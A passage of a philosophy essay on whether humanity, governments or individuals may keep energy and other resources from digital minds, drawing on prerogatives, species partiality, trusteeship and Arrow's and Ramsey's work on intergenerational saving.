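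She can avoid this result on Bennett's broader account of the permission. If she cares about her neighbours' losses as much as her own, she may multiply all 1,000 lost months by 200, which gives 200,000, more than 120,000. A cap would also let her vote against the proposal if her own loss were large enough. And she might object that the proposal would take energy from people who are entitled to keep it. None of these replies depends on a permission that belongs to humanity.

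### A treaty body or a world government

Wringe suggests that a world state or worldwide federation could give humanity the kind of decision structure it now lacks. Humanity could then have duties according to Collins's and de Haan's accounts. If group agents have no grounds of their own to object that a duty is too demanding, digital minds could ask a world government for everything it controlled, and only the harm to people would limit what it owed the digital minds.

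Individual states already face such demands, but a world government would have fewer excuses. A state can argue that if it gives up half its energy, its rivals will overpower it. A world government could make the same cut everywhere, so nobody would fall behind. A treaty body would change less. If 190 states set up an organisation to manage a shared energy reserve, it could have a duty to give digital minds some of that reserve. But the duty would belong to the organisation, which would have no authority over anything else.

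If people have a duty to organise for the sake of digital minds, staying disunited will not excuse them from these demands indefinitely. Collins thinks that unorganised people sometimes have a duty to form a collective, and *Individuals, society and the world* defends a collective duty to establish a global institution to tackle climate change. Wringe (2025), in *Collective Regret and Collective Obligation without Collective Agents*, argues that people can rightly feel a kind of collective regret about a harm that no existing agent could have prevented, provided they could have formed an agent able to prevent it.

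A duty to found a world government would fall on individuals, who could consider what they stood to lose. If the new government would predictably take everything from them, a cap would allow each to refuse to help, but a multiplier might not, for the same reason as in the vote.

People might also found a group agent for other reasons, such as preventing war, and later discover that it had a duty to give their energy away. Schwenkenbecher points out that once individuals have created a group agent, they no longer determine what it does. Its constitution could reserve energy for humans, but that might only delay the transfer.

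### Who belongs to humanity

Wringe defines the "global collective" as all the rational agents in the world's population at a given time. Taken literally, this includes digital minds that can reason and excludes newborn babies. That may be a sensible boundary for a duty, since only rational agents can work out what the duty requires. But people who claim a permission for humanity want it to protect babies against the claims of digital minds, so they need a different boundary.

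A biological definition of humanity would exclude uploaded people. Suppose doctors scan a dying woman's brain and run an emulation of it on a computer. The emulation remembers her wedding and telephones her children every Sunday. If the woman has survived the procedure, it is hard to believe that she no longer belongs to humanity.

But if she still belongs, her gains are also gains for humanity. Suppose she needs as little energy as the digital minds in the illustration. Energy that would give her biological neighbour one more month of life would then give her 120, so giving it to her instead would add 119 months to humanity's total. A permission for humanity to favour itself would not justify withholding the energy from her, and the neighbour could rely only on a permission of her own. If the uploaded woman made a million copies of herself, and they counted as members too, most of humanity's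 interests might soon be those of software.

Whether uploaded people count as humanity might depend on whether biological humans still exist. De Haan cites Nozick's example of the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers whom the Nazis drove out of Austria. In the example, nine members go on meeting in the United States and three in Istanbul. Nozick thought that the American group would be the real Circle, but that if it had not existed, the Istanbul group would have been. By similar reasoning, uploaded people might be an offshoot of humanity while biological humans existed, but become its continuation if biological humans died out. Giving all the energy to uploaded people would then not end humanity, although the biological humans would still die.

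Digital minds that were never biological can also have strong ties to human society. One might grow up in a human family, go to the local school and later pay taxes. It would take part in human life far more than a man who has lived alone on an island since childhood. When its human sister asked what "we" should do about their ageing parents, she would naturally include it. Anyone who wants the permission to cover only biological humans has to explain why it should protect the man on the island from the claims of digital minds, but not protect the digital sibling.

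## Favouring one's own group: governments, nations and the human species

Individual people may be permitted to keep resources for humanity even if humanity has no such permission as a collective. When a man pays for his brother's operation although the same money would cure two strangers, his justification is his tie to his brother, not their membership in a collective agent. If being human is a tie of that kind, each person could favour other humans over digital minds, and officials could do so on their behalf.

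Favouring oneself is easily confused with favouring one's associates or serving the people one represents. Suppose fuel runs short one winter. A woman who keeps her own fuel is using an agent-centred prerogative. If she gives her spare fuel to her brother rather than to two colder strangers, she favours an associate, and she may even have a duty to do so. If she also manages a fund that buys fuel for a care home, she must spend the money on the residents whether or not she is fond of them, and she must not use it to heat her brother's house.

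The difference matters most when she wants to be generous to strangers. She is free to give away her own fuel, though it may be wrong to give away fuel that her freezing brother needs. But she normally needs the residents' agreement to give away their fuel, even to people who need it more. A government that reserves energy for its citizens is more like the fund's manager than like someone protecting her own comfort.

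### What changes with public office

In his 1978 essay *Ruthlessness in Public Life*, Nagel traces morality to two concerns: what will happen and what one is doing. The first requires people to produce the best results. The second forbids certain ways of treating others and also leaves each person room for a life of her own, free from the constant demand to do good. That room is much like Scheffler's prerogative. Nagel argues that public institutions have no such room in dealing with individuals, because institutions have no private lives and an official's role rarely takes up her whole life. A minister may pay for her daughter's piano lessons from her salary but not from the education budget.

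Nagel concludes that public decisions should give more weight to results than private ones do, and should treat everyone in the relevant population equally. In a footnote he imagines a giant who, like a state, has immense power over the lives of millions of ordinary people. He doubts that the giant would have to act mainly on impersonal grounds, since the giant, unlike a state, would presumably have a personal life.

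Collins and Lawford-Smith report John Broome's view that governments have a serious duty to make life good, and that individuals have a weaker one. They think this begs the question, and that governments' greater resources are only a difference of degree. The point about resources could be raised against Nagel, but his argument does not depend on them, because the giant has as much power as a state and still keeps his prerogative.

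Robert Goodin defended a similar view in his 1995 book *Utilitarianism as a Public Philosophy*. Critics often complain that utilitarianism is too cold and impersonal to guide a friend or a parent. Goodin answered that these qualities are virtues in public officials, who should not favour their friends and who usually choose general policies without knowing much about the individuals affected. A health minister comparing two vaccines may know roughly how many lives each would save, but not whose. Someone could therefore reject utilitarianism as a guide to private life and still want governments to follow it.

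If Nagel and Goodin are right, officials cannot refuse digital minds by appealing to a prerogative of their own. But Nagel allows states something like a prerogative towards other states. A state may stay out of other countries' disputes and favour its own population, "though not at any cost whatever to the rest of the world". So a government may favour its human citizens over digital minds that run on servers abroad, up to some limit that Nagel does not specify, but once it has admitted digital minds as residents, it has to treat them as equals. It would be odd if a mind could greatly strengthen its claim by moving to a data centre across the border. A world government would have no outsiders to disfavour unless it excluded the digital minds living under it from its population.

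Nagel also limits what officials can owe to the people they serve. Signing a contract with the Mafia doesn't give anyone a duty to kill indebted gamblers, and even parents can't commit themselves to serving their children in complete disregard of everyone else. An official's power may exist mainly to benefit her institution's members, but the bans on harming outsiders still apply. A minister who says she is obliged to consider only the national interest is therefore mistaken.

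Taxation raises a further difficulty for deriving a government's permission from its citizens' permissions. In Nagel's example, it is wrong for someone who earns $2,000 a year to rob someone who earns $100,000, but a government may tax the richer person and spend some of the money on the poorer one. Nagel denies that such a system is equivalent to many individual acts that private morality would allow. He also thinks it could achieve results that a duty of charity would not. So a citizen's permission not to donate does not by itself protect her from a tax. If a government had to promote the welfare of digital minds as well as that of humans, it might use taxes to obtain energy for digital minds that no individual had a duty to donate.

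Nagel wants governments to value people's freedom to lead their own lives without constant demands to do good. That would count against taxing humans until they had nothing left to live for. But he treats this freedom as one good among others, and digital minds could presumably have it too.

### What a trustee may keep

Officials can instead claim to exercise the permissions of the people they represent. Suppose a man develops dementia and his niece takes charge of his savings. When he was well, he was permitted to turn down most requests from charities. His niece may turn them down too, and his family would be alarmed if she gave his money to people who needed it more. By the same reasoning, a government may keep energy for its citizens if each of them would be permitted to keep it for herself.

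This would solve the problem of the woman who had to vote to give away everyone's energy because she could not apply her multiplier to her neighbours' losses. A trustee applies each beneficiary's multiplier to that beneficiary's own loss, so she is not favouring herself. In the voting example, each of 1,000 people would lose a month of life and digital minds would gain 120 months from each contribution, so a trustee may keep all the energy if the multiplier M is 200.

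But a person's prerogative does not usually give anyone else a reason to put extra weight on her losses. If a stranger with a boat can rescue either one drowning woman or five other people, he has no reason to multiply the value of her life by 200. The niece differs from the stranger because she acts in her uncle's name and the savings are his. This argument is convincing for private savings, but less so for a public reserve of energy, which the government may control even if no citizen ever had a claim to a particular share.

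Appointing a trustee also cannot give people more latitude than they had before. If M were 100, each of the 1,000 people would have a duty to give, because 120 is more than 100 × 1. They should not be able to escape this duty by asking somebody else to look after their energy, just as a debtor still owes money after hiring an accountant. If a trustee has no authority to make the gift, the beneficiaries may have a duty to instruct her to make it.

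Children and people with severe dementia can't give such instructions, but their trustees must still make some sacrifices for outsiders. If a guardian is carrying an orphan's new shoes when she sees a child drowning in a pond, she should wade in, even if this ruins the shoes, and explain to the orphan later.

A trustee may not be generous on her beneficiaries' behalf, so in one respect she has less latitude than they do. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 people would rather give and 400 would not. If the trustee keeps everything, she prevents 72,000 months of digital life that the 600 were willing to provide, but if she gives everything, she makes the 400 bear a sacrifice they were entitled to refuse. She should let each person decide, and send the digital minds only what the 600 choose to give.

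This is harder when the energy can't be divided. A majority vote might settle the matter politically, but voters who favour the gift can waive only their own permissions. If the gift goes ahead, the objectors lose their own energy, whereas if it is blocked, the donors lose a chance to give away other people's. The objectors therefore seem to have the stronger complaint, unless the government has some independent authority to impose the sacrifice, as Nagel thinks it does with taxes.

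Trusteeship therefore turns the citizens' permission into something closer to a duty for officials. Officials must keep the energy of citizens who haven't agreed to give it away, up to the amount those citizens may keep for themselves. An official who gave away the whole reserve would not deserve the admiration that Urmson's soldier deserves for throwing himself on a grenade, because she would be sacrificing other people without their agreement.

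### Loyalty to the human species

A trustee can also ask whether her beneficiaries may favour other humans simply because they are human. Shulman and Bostrom mention, without endorsing it, the view that communities or species may privilege their members over outsiders who are equally deserving and have the same moral status. They observe that most states already act in roughly this way, by being more generous to their own citizens than to foreigners who are poorer and would benefit more.

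Williams gives the best-known defence of loyalty to the species in *The Human Prejudice*. He argues that people can favour humans simply because humans are more important to us. Critics of "speciesism" often assume that this preference requires believing that humans have a special importance in the universe, but Williams replies that nothing is important to the universe. Nor does he base the preference on language or culture, since the diversity of insects is just as spectacular, and caring more about literature is another human preference. When we hear that human beings are in a burning building, we try to rescue them without first asking what abilities they have.

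Williams also imagined humans meeting intelligent, morally better aliens who conclude that the universe would be improved by removing our prejudices or by removing us, as recounted in *A Sensible Speciesism?* (Grau 2016). He suspected that philosophers who see no moral significance in being human would have to collaborate with the aliens. He compared humans who resist to an ethnic or cultural group defending its identity against another group that wants to dominate or absorb it.

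An alien invasion resembles a conflict with super-beneficiaries, but loyalty to the species may not explain why resisting the invasion seems justified. People may defend themselves against any attacker, and an alien who opposed the invasion could take their side without being human. Digital minds who ask for energy because they will otherwise cease to exist are not attacking anyone, so the invasion example doesn't show whether species loyalty justifies refusing to help them.

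Julian Savulescu replied to Williams with a version of the burning building case in which the humans inside are permanently unconscious. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2016), in *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement*, argue that far fewer people would feel that every available resource should go into this rescue. They conclude that what matters most in the original case is that the humans inside are persons, with the mental capacities this involves. They also imagine a rescuer who can save either a permanently unconscious human or a benevolent extraterrestrial who is a person. They think she must save the extraterrestrial.

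In another of their cases, the human in the building is a person too. They find it plausible that the rescuer may choose the human, which would allow some partiality towards humanity. But the case shows at most that being human may break a tie, because the two victims have equally strong claims.

The philosopher G. A. Cohen, whom Pugh and colleagues also discuss, gives a different reason to protect humanity. He defended a bias towards keeping valuable things that already exist, even when something better could replace them. We might refuse to demolish the Great Pyramid to make room for a finer one, and a family might keep an old dining table because of the conversations they have had around it. Cohen thought people have reason to preserve human beings partly because "they are us".

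This captures what many people would find disturbing about replacing humanity with happier digital minds. But Cohen accepted that a large enough gain could outweigh the bias. His argument is also much stronger against extinction than against giving up some spare energy. Once digital minds exist, the bias also counts against replacing them.

### The comparison with racism

Shulman and Bostrom warn that people have used similar arguments to justify oppressing other humans and abusing animals. They ask whether discriminating between humans and digital minds would resemble a doctrine of racial supremacy. A white supremacist could agree that nobody is important to the universe and add that white people are more important to him. If this reasoning doesn't excuse racism, it is unclear why it should excuse favouring humans.

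Williams thought that racism and the preference for humans have different structures. In his view, racists have seldom treated race as a sufficient reason in itself. They either discriminated without explaining themselves or, when challenged, invented false claims about intelligence and character. By contrast, people openly say that they support human rights, and they treat "it's a human being" as a reason that needs no further justification. Williams conceded that, despite this difference, the preference for humans might still be a prejudice.

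Savulescu objects that the difference is accidental, since racists could treat race as a basic reason, and people who favour humans could rationalise their attitude by claiming that only humans have souls. Grau answers that Williams was describing how these attitudes have actually worked, and that a fact about people can be deep without being necessary. He adds that someone who values rationality but not humanity has no firmer foundation for her values than Williams had for his.

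Grau is probably right about what Williams meant, but the moral problem remains. White residents of a town could openly favour one another without making false claims about anyone's abilities. Their attitude would have the structure that Williams found in the human prejudice, and it would still be racist. That structure therefore can't be what makes favouring humans acceptable.

Williams gave another reason for treating animals differently from oppressed people. Oppressed groups eventually speak for themselves, whereas animals can neither ask for a justification nor understand one, so humans will always act as their trustees. A digital mind might ask for a justification on the day it was created. By this test, it would count with oppressed people, and human officials could not simply decide what was good for it.

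A more promising way to distinguish the cases is to ask which relationships are worth having. Pugh and colleagues note that you might be permitted to save your drowning brother instead of two strangers, but not to save one person instead of two because he shares your race. John Cottingham proposed that partiality is justified when people need it to flourish. Family love meets this condition, and he thought the evidence showed that societies do better without racial favouritism. But on this view, racism would be acceptable if it happened to make people flourish.

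On Scheffler's account, special responsibilities arise instead from relationships that people have reason to value for their own sake. As Collins and Lawford-Smith explain, these people need not know each other, so two members of a fan club can have responsibilities to one another even if neither knows the other exists. Two humans on different continents might be related in a similar way. But the relationship has to be worth valuing for its own sake, and sharing a species does not obviously meet that condition any more than sharing a blood group does. Pugh and colleagues report that Scheffler and Cottingham are sceptical about partiality towards humanity.

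Pugh and colleagues suggest that shared history could supply what is missing. Humans developed their distinctive capacities together, over a biological and cultural history that no other species shared. This makes the tie more than a classification, but racial groups have histories too. Solidarity among the descendants of enslaved people seems admirable, but a similar appeal to history by the descendants of slave owners would not justify excluding anyone. To judge favouritism, we have to know what it does to outsiders as well as where it comes from. An emulation of a woman's brain would also have much the same claim to human history as she had.

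Vulnerability explains some of these judgements better. Collins and Lawford-Smith describe one account on which we owe more to friends and family because they are especially vulnerable to what we do. A persecuted minority may need its members to look after one another, whereas a dominant group usually does not. But this account does not always favour humans. During a power cut, people can light a fire, but a digital mind may stop running. If digital minds later controlled the economy, humans would become the vulnerable ones. Shulman and Bostrom compare humans in that position with minorities whose needs are expensive to meet, such as elderly and disabled people.

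Pugh and colleagues report that Jeff McMahan suggests another limit. Even if membership of the human species had value in itself, it would justify doing only "marginally more" for humans, and would not lower the standard for treating other beings. This distinguishes partiality from racial supremacy, which denies people what they are owed. A father takes nothing from the children next door by giving his daughter an extra present, but he would wrong them by keeping them out of school for her sake.

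Pugh and colleagues' reasons for favouring humans similarly apply only after people have met their more stringent duties to non-human persons. If these duties include providing energy to digital minds that would otherwise cease to exist, humans must do that first, but they may keep much more if the duties only prohibit harming such minds. So we need to decide what we owe digital minds before we can settle the charge of racism.

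Some differences in treatment can be justified without appealing to partiality. Shulman and Bostrom point out that certain digital minds could differ from one another more than a human mind differs from a cat's, so people might have different duties to them. If one mind can pause for a month without distress, it has a weaker claim to uninterrupted power than a patient on a ventilator. However, such differences would not justify treating a brain emulation worse than a similar human, or ignoring a mind whose needs are greater.

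### Whether partiality can outweigh the numbers

Even legitimate partiality may be too weak to justify humans keeping their energy. If a fellow human's interests counted for 10% more than a digital mind's, the comparison in the energy example would still be 1.1 months of life against 120. Many people would save a brother instead of two strangers, but few would let 120 foreigners drown to save a fellow citizen they had never met. Belonging to the same species is a weaker tie than sharing a citizenship.

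The behaviour of states seems to support a much larger multiplier. Rich countries pay for medical treatments at home when the same money would save many more years of life abroad, and most of their citizens don't think this is wrong. Perhaps partiality has more force when people decide how to spend their own money than when they choose whom to save from drowning. People may also find it easier to ignore foreigners they can't see. Shulman and Bostrom note that cosmopolitans, who think that national borders should not limit moral concern, criticise such spending. Anyone who uses it to justify keeping energy from digital minds has to show that it is more than a widespread moral failure.

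Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2026), in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, argue that if certain scientific claims about animals and AI are true, several familiar moral principles would require people to give humanity much lower priority. One of them is tempted to conclude that humanity does not deserve its usual priority, while the other would rather replace or qualify any principle that implies this.

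Their argument about insects shows why the choice is difficult. There are about 10 quintillion insects. If each has at least a millionth of the average human's capacity for pleasure and pain, and moral concern should be proportional to that capacity, then together they count for at least as much as 10 trillion humans, more than a thousand times the human population. Many people will take this as evidence against the principle and may then distrust it when it favours digital minds.

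Some digital minds could still have a claim even if we rejected the principle. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong also consider the principle that anyone with at least a human capacity for conscious practical deliberation deserves at least equal rights. This principle does not depend on adding up tiny amounts of pleasure, and it would apply to a single digital mind as much as to a trillion. Someone who puts her neighbour before ten million ants can consistently accept it.

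*Longtermist EA's Hidden Human Bias* argues from impartiality against people who want to improve the far future. It grants that human control might be good, but doubts that impartial altruists should make preserving it a top priority. Someone who defends partiality can accept this, since she never claimed to be impartial. But she then has to give up the claim that human control is best for everyone, and argue instead that humans may prefer it even if it makes others worse off.

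### Social ties that include digital minds

People could favour those who are socially closest to them instead of relying on species membership. Shulman and Bostrom think a principle like this is presumably needed to justify how people and states now direct most of their aid. But digital minds could work as administrators, advisers or personal assistants, and people might have closer ties to them than to humans on the other side of the world.

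Suppose a digital assistant has looked after a widow for ten years, knows her children and has sat up with her through several illnesses. If she may favour those close to her, she may give a month's spare energy to the assistant instead of a human stranger. The principle she hoped would protect humans from digital minds would then permit her to favour a digital mind over a human.

Copying makes social closeness harder to apply. If the assistant makes a thousand copies of itself, every copy will remember the ten years of care. The widow might have special ties to all of them, which would give her a thousand close friends at once. Or she might have a tie only to the one that stays with her, although the others remember her just as well and care about her just as much. Human friendship offers little guidance, because human friends have never been copied. Shulman and Bostrom leave open whether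 an exact copy is a new person or another instance of the same one.

Digital minds could also favour one another. Those that think thousands of times faster than humans might find human conversation unbearably slow and spend nearly all their time together. Their ties to each other could become much closer than their ties to any human. If they came to control the energy supply, they could justify keeping it as humans once had, by claiming that a group may favour its own members.

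## A precedent: how much one generation may keep from later ones

Economists have long debated whether a whole population may keep resources that would do more good for others. People can consume their income or invest it, and because investment makes the economy grow, what they give up can benefit later generations much more. If everyone's welfare counts equally, whenever they live, each generation seems obliged to live frugally for the sake of later, richer ones. Hardly anyone accepts this conclusion. The economist Kenneth Arrow rejected it by arguing that an entire generation has something like an agent-centred prerogative.

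### Why impartial concern seems to demand extreme saving

In 1928 the Cambridge mathematician and philosopher Frank Ramsey asked how much of its income a nation should save. He gave later enjoyments the same weight as earlier ones because he thought discounting later ones was "ethically indefensible". But as Arrow (1995) points out in *Intergenerational Equity and the Rate of Discount in Long-Term Social Investment*, Ramsey also admitted that his rule required far more saving than anyone would normally suggest.

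The economist Tjalling Koopmans later gave an argument that makes the problem look even worse. Arrow restates it with a simple case, which we can put in terms of bread. Every generation receives the same number of loaves, which go stale if nobody eats them. Only the first generation can invest, and for each loaf it gives up, every later generation receives an extra twentieth of a loaf. The first generation's loss is finite, but the total gain to later generations grows without limit. Any sacrifice is therefore worth making, and a larger one is always better, so the first generation should go as close to starvation as it can.

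Koopmans wanted to treat all generations alike, but he proved that no ranking of endless futures can do so if it is continuous and counts every improvement for a single generation as making the whole future better. Arrow concedes that an investment open to only one generation is artificial. However, the required saving is still very high when every generation can invest.

### The best saving rate in a simple model

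Suppose a population of constant size owns wealth W, which yields an income of r × W each year. The return, r, might be 5%. People save a share s of their income and consume the rest, so their wealth grows by s × r × W a year. Its growth rate, g, is therefore s × r, and consumption grows at the same rate if s stays constant.

As people get richer, an extra dollar benefits them less. The parameter η (eta) is roughly the percentage by which that benefit falls when consumption rises by 1%. If η is 2, someone who consumes twice as much as her grandmother did benefits a quarter as much from an extra dollar.

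Now compare consuming a dollar this year with investing it and consuming the proceeds next year. Investing increases the sum by r, but people will be richer by then, so each dollar will be worth less by η × g. If r is greater than η × g, they should save more, and if it is smaller, they should save less. At the best saving rate the two are equal:

r = η × g = η × s × r.

Dividing both sides by η × r gives

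s = 1/η.

People should therefore save 67% of their income if η is 1.5, and 50% if η is 2. The return r cancels out because a higher return makes saving more productive but also makes later people richer, so they need less help. The model requires η to be above 1 because at lower values people could always do better by postponing consumption, and there would be no best plan.

A discount rate, ρ (rho), reduces the weight of later welfare by a fixed percentage each year, simply because it comes later. An investment then has to make up for this reduction as well, so r = ρ + η × g, and the best saving rate is

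s = (r − ρ)/(η × r).

If r is 5%, ρ is 1% and η is 1.5, people should save 4/7.5 of their income, or 53%. The table gives the best saving rate for other values of η and ρ, with r still at 5%.

| Value of η | No discounting | ρ = 1% | ρ = 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 67% | 53% | 27% |
| 2 | 50% | 40% | 20% |
| 4 | 25% | 20% | 10% |

Arrow reports estimates of η of 1.5 or less, which imply a saving rate of at least two-thirds without discounting. A family with an income of $30,000 would have to live on $10,000. At a 5% return, consumption would grow by about 3.3% a year, so a family would be consuming $30,000 a year after 33 years. Arrow calls saving this much an "incredible and unacceptable strain" on the present generation.

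The model leaves out a great deal. Critics object that technology improves even when people don't save, which makes later generations richer and lowers the best saving rate. But Mogensen notes in *Moral demands and the far future* that the rate could fall a long way and still seem excessive. One attempt to make Ramsey's model more realistic produced rates of up to 50%.

Both ways of lowering the rate have awkward consequences. Mogensen calculates that with a discount rate of only 1% a year, sparing one living person a one-in-a-million risk of death would be worth about as much as preventing four million billion deaths 5,000 years from now. Raising η instead reduces what the present generation must give up for its richer successors, but it increases what rich people owe the poor today. At η = 2, someone who lives on $36,000 a year would have to give up as much as half of it to keep someone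 who lives on $360 from losing $3.60.

### Arrow's permission for a generation

Arrow accepts that impartial morality treats all generations alike, but he denies that people must always comply with it fully. He credits Scheffler with the idea that a person's obligations depend partly on her own point of view, and he applies it to generations in both the 1995 lecture and a closely related essay, *Discounting, morality, and gaming* (Arrow 1999). In his view, each generation may give its own welfare full weight and give every later generation's welfare the same lower weight. People living 100 years from now would therefore count as much as people living 200 years from now.

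No generation controls what its successors do with the capital it leaves. Suppose parents go without luxuries to preserve a forest for their great-grandchildren. Their children also favour themselves and may cut down half the trees. If the parents expect this, they have less reason to make the sacrifice. The economists Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak analysed such a game between generations in 1968. Arrow observes that the generations would save roughly as if they all applied a constant discount rate, although none values the future that way.

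Arrow's weights do not help in Koopmans's case. Suppose the first generation may give its own loss 100 times the weight of later generations' gains. If giving up a loaf would gain each later generation a twentieth of a loaf, the first generation may refuse as long as no more than 2,000 generations will benefit, because 2,000 twentieths make 100 loaves. But if the benefits continue forever, their total will eventually exceed any finite multiple of the loss. The game between generations doesn't help either, since the later generations have no chance to waste the investment.

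Arrow also says that the agent is the generation itself. This is harmless in the simple model, where everyone alive at the same time is equally rich and a generation's loss is what each member loses. But in a real country, a saving rate of two-thirds would leave some families hungry and others with fewer holidays. A real generation also has no procedure for making decisions, so Arrow assumes the step from one person to a group that defenders of humanity's permission have to justify. His argument would be more secure if he claimed only that each person may refuse to save two-thirds of her own income.

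### A permission is not a discount

Arrow offers his argument as a foundation for discounting, but a discount rate has implications that a permission to favour oneself does not. Suppose an official must choose between two equally expensive sites for nuclear waste. A site in the desert will leak in 100 years and kill ten people, while a site on the coast will leak in 800 years and kill 1,000. At a discount rate of 1%, the deaths at the desert site count as 3.7 present deaths and those at the coastal site as 0.35, so the official should choose the coast. A prerogative gives her no reason to do so, because neither site costs her generation more than the other.

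The equal weights Arrow gives to later generations would also favour the desert. Only the discount rate he derives from them favours the coast, and that rate describes how much generations would save if each favoured itself. Using it to compare the two sites would confuse a prediction about behaviour with a judgement about how much later deaths matter.

Discounting also implies that a generation that saved two-thirds of its income might be making the world worse, because later welfare would matter less. If that generation had a prerogative to keep more for itself, it would be doing more good than it had to. Mogensen therefore sides with Parfit, who thought we should limit the sacrifices morality can require rather than discount later benefits.

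The difference between a discount and a prerogative also matters for digital minds. Suppose a doctor can relieve either a digital mind's agony or a human stranger's mild headache. A large enough discount on digital welfare would lead her to treat the headache, but a prerogative would not, since neither pain is hers.

### Rawls's just savings principle

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls limited how much each generation must save for later ones, without appealing to a discount or a prerogative. He rejected giving people's interests less weight just because they live later. But he also objected that maximising total welfare could force poor generations to make heavy sacrifices for successors who would be far better off.

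Rawls asked which savings principle people would choose if they did not know which generation they belonged to. He thought they would set a savings rate for each stage of development, choosing rates they could wish earlier generations had followed. Poor societies would save less and richer ones more, until they had enough to establish just institutions. After that, each generation would have to preserve those institutions but would not have to make its successors any richer.

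This duty is limited, so people do not need a permission that excuses them from part of it. A generation that passes on just institutions and spends everything else has saved as much as justice requires. By analogy, humans might owe digital minds whatever they need to live as equals under fair institutions, but not the greatest possible welfare. Meeting that duty could still take a lot of resources, because each new mind would have the same claim. Rawls's principle also covers only justice, so humans might have a further duty to be generous.

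### When the future is very large

Ramsey's model is about how well off later people will be. People today may also affect whether later people exist. Mogensen argues that, in that case, a multiplier gives people today almost no protection.

If the Earth supports a billion people at a time for another billion years, and each lives for a century, there will be 10¹⁶ more lives. An act that reduced the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then be worth 100 million lives on average. Under Scheffler's rule, a woman may refuse to give up her life for that reduction only if she may value her life more than 100 million times as much as a stranger's.

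Digital minds make the figures much larger. Mogensen cites a calculation by Bostrom that assigns a 1% probability to estimates on which humanity spreads to the stars and many minds run on computers. Reducing the risk by even a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would then be worth 10²⁰ lives. To be free to refuse that sacrifice, someone would need a multiplier of more than 10²⁰. That multiplier would also permit her to refuse a one-in-ten-billion risk of death when taking it was certain to save eight billion people. Mogensen finds this incredible, since people run larger risks when they drive to the supermarket.

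These calculations count creating good lives as a benefit, which many people deny. Mogensen replies that preventing lives of terrible suffering would still matter, and that a very long future could contain an enormous number of such lives. A cap on required sacrifices would avoid the whole problem.

Morality can demand a great deal even when the world is not in a bad state. Elizabeth Ashford, whom Mogensen discusses, attributes the heavy demands of utilitarianism to a constant emergency, in which extreme poverty threatens people whom the rich could easily help. In the savings model, everyone in a generation has the same wealth and there is no emergency, but the demand is still heavy because investment is so productive. Digital minds could similarly have very large claims in a prosperous world if a little energy did a great deal for them.

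Other people's cooperation doesn't reduce the demand to save either. The duty is heaviest when every later generation does its part, because we have less reason to save what our successors will squander. Under Murphy's fair-share principle, people can't excuse themselves from saving by complaining that their ancestors saved too little. The principle protects people from having to do what others could still do themselves, and their ancestors are dead and can no longer save.

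### Whether high stakes override a prerogative

Someone could reject utilitarianism and still think a prerogative gives way when enough is at stake. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, argue that people ought to choose an option close to the best when the stakes are very high, no serious moral restrictions apply and the personal prerogatives are "comparatively minor". They think today's most important decisions meet these conditions, and that people should therefore usually do what is nearly best for the distant future. One of their examples is wartime, when people may lose their ordinary permission to enjoy luxuries, live with their families and even avoid serious danger.

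If "comparatively minor" means minor compared with the stakes, even a woman's permission to keep her life becomes minor once enough other lives are at risk. If it means minor compared with other prerogatives, the argument covers only modest sacrifices, and Greaves and MacAskill's discussion fits this second reading. They allow that some prerogatives may be absolute, perhaps including the permission to save one's own child, and their clearest cases concern which charity to support or which career to choose. They are less certain about how much a person or society should give in total, but they think that even if there is a limit, rich societies are nowhere near it. *The moral case for long-term thinking* (MacAskill, Greaves and Thornley, 2021) also bases the duty on large benefits and comparatively small personal sacrifices.

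On this reading, the argument could require humans to run digital minds on energy they would otherwise spend on luxuries, but not on the energy that keeps them alive, because giving that up is not a minor sacrifice. Anyone who argues that humanity must hand over everything has to defend the more demanding reading, which in effect denies that there is any cap.

In *Staking Our Future*, Mogensen argues against a broader principle, that high stakes tend to make prerogatives and restrictions insignificant. One can resist this principle by denying that small benefits to many people add up to a strong moral reason. The philosopher Karri Heikkinen argues that the principle conflicts with any moral theory that even partly rejects adding up claims in this way.

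Greaves and MacAskill reply that such theories excuse too much. During the Second World War, a British man's decision to fight would have made hardly any difference to any particular person's safety, yet he may still have had a duty to enlist. However, they concede that their examples don't involve leaving identifiable people to die, whereas a conflict with existing digital minds might. If a city could either keep its fountains running or save a particular mind from permanent shutdown, that mind would have a strong claim even without combining its claim with those of others.

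Charlotte Unruh questions whether there is any general duty to bring about the best result. As *In defense of stakes sensitivity* presents her view, people should help others often enough but have considerable freedom to choose whom to help and how. Humanity would then not need a special permission to keep resources from digital minds, because it would have no unlimited duty to them.

The essay's reply to Unruh is that this freedom is hard to defend when helping requires no sacrifice. Suppose a man could save a drowning stranger by pressing a button that activates a robot lifeguard. He chooses not to press it because saving her would do nothing for music, the cause he supports. Almost everyone would condemn him. Now suppose he also has a button that benefits the arts, and he can press only one of the two. Some people may think he is free to support the arts if a single life is at stake, but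 not if the lifeguard button would prevent a genocide. This is good evidence that the size of the benefit matters when the choice requires little sacrifice, but not that he would have to press a button that killed him.

Governments may have less freedom than the man at the button. Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, suggest that the usual case for giving great weight to the distant future may be stronger for institutions than for individuals. Greaves and MacAskill propose that results matter more in public morality partly because governments tend to have more at stake. Nagel attributed the difference to institutions having no private lives to protect. On either view, even if each member of a generation may refuse a sacrifice, their government might still have a duty to save more.

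### How far later generations resemble digital minds

Later generations usually inherit more than their predecessors had, even when their predecessors save much less than the best amount. In the simple model, people who save only 20% of their income at a 5% return leave an economy that grows by 1% a year, so consumption doubles in about 70 years. Their low saving only makes their successors' gains smaller. Digital minds, however, may be alive at the same time as humans and need the same electricity, so they would stop running if humans used it all.

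Digital minds that already exist also have a complaint that future people may lack. A different savings policy changes who meets whom and when they have children, so after a few generations it produces entirely different people. Those who inherit less can't say that the policy made them worse off, as long as their lives are worth living, because they would not have existed under the alternative. This is the non-identity problem, which *Staking Our Future* also uses to question whether people must do what is best for the distant future. The problem does not weaken the claim of a mind that is already running and would survive if it received more power.

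For the same reason, an objection from David Sobel applies to digital minds, though it fails for future people. Sobel argued that moral theories that let the rich keep their luxuries demand a great deal of the poor, who have to go without medicine and food. Mogensen answers that future people usually bear no such burden, since they would not exist if the present generation had acted differently. But humanity's permission burdens a digital mind that stops running for lack of power as directly as the luxuries of the rich burden a poor person. Only digital minds that nobody has created yet resemble future generations in this respect.

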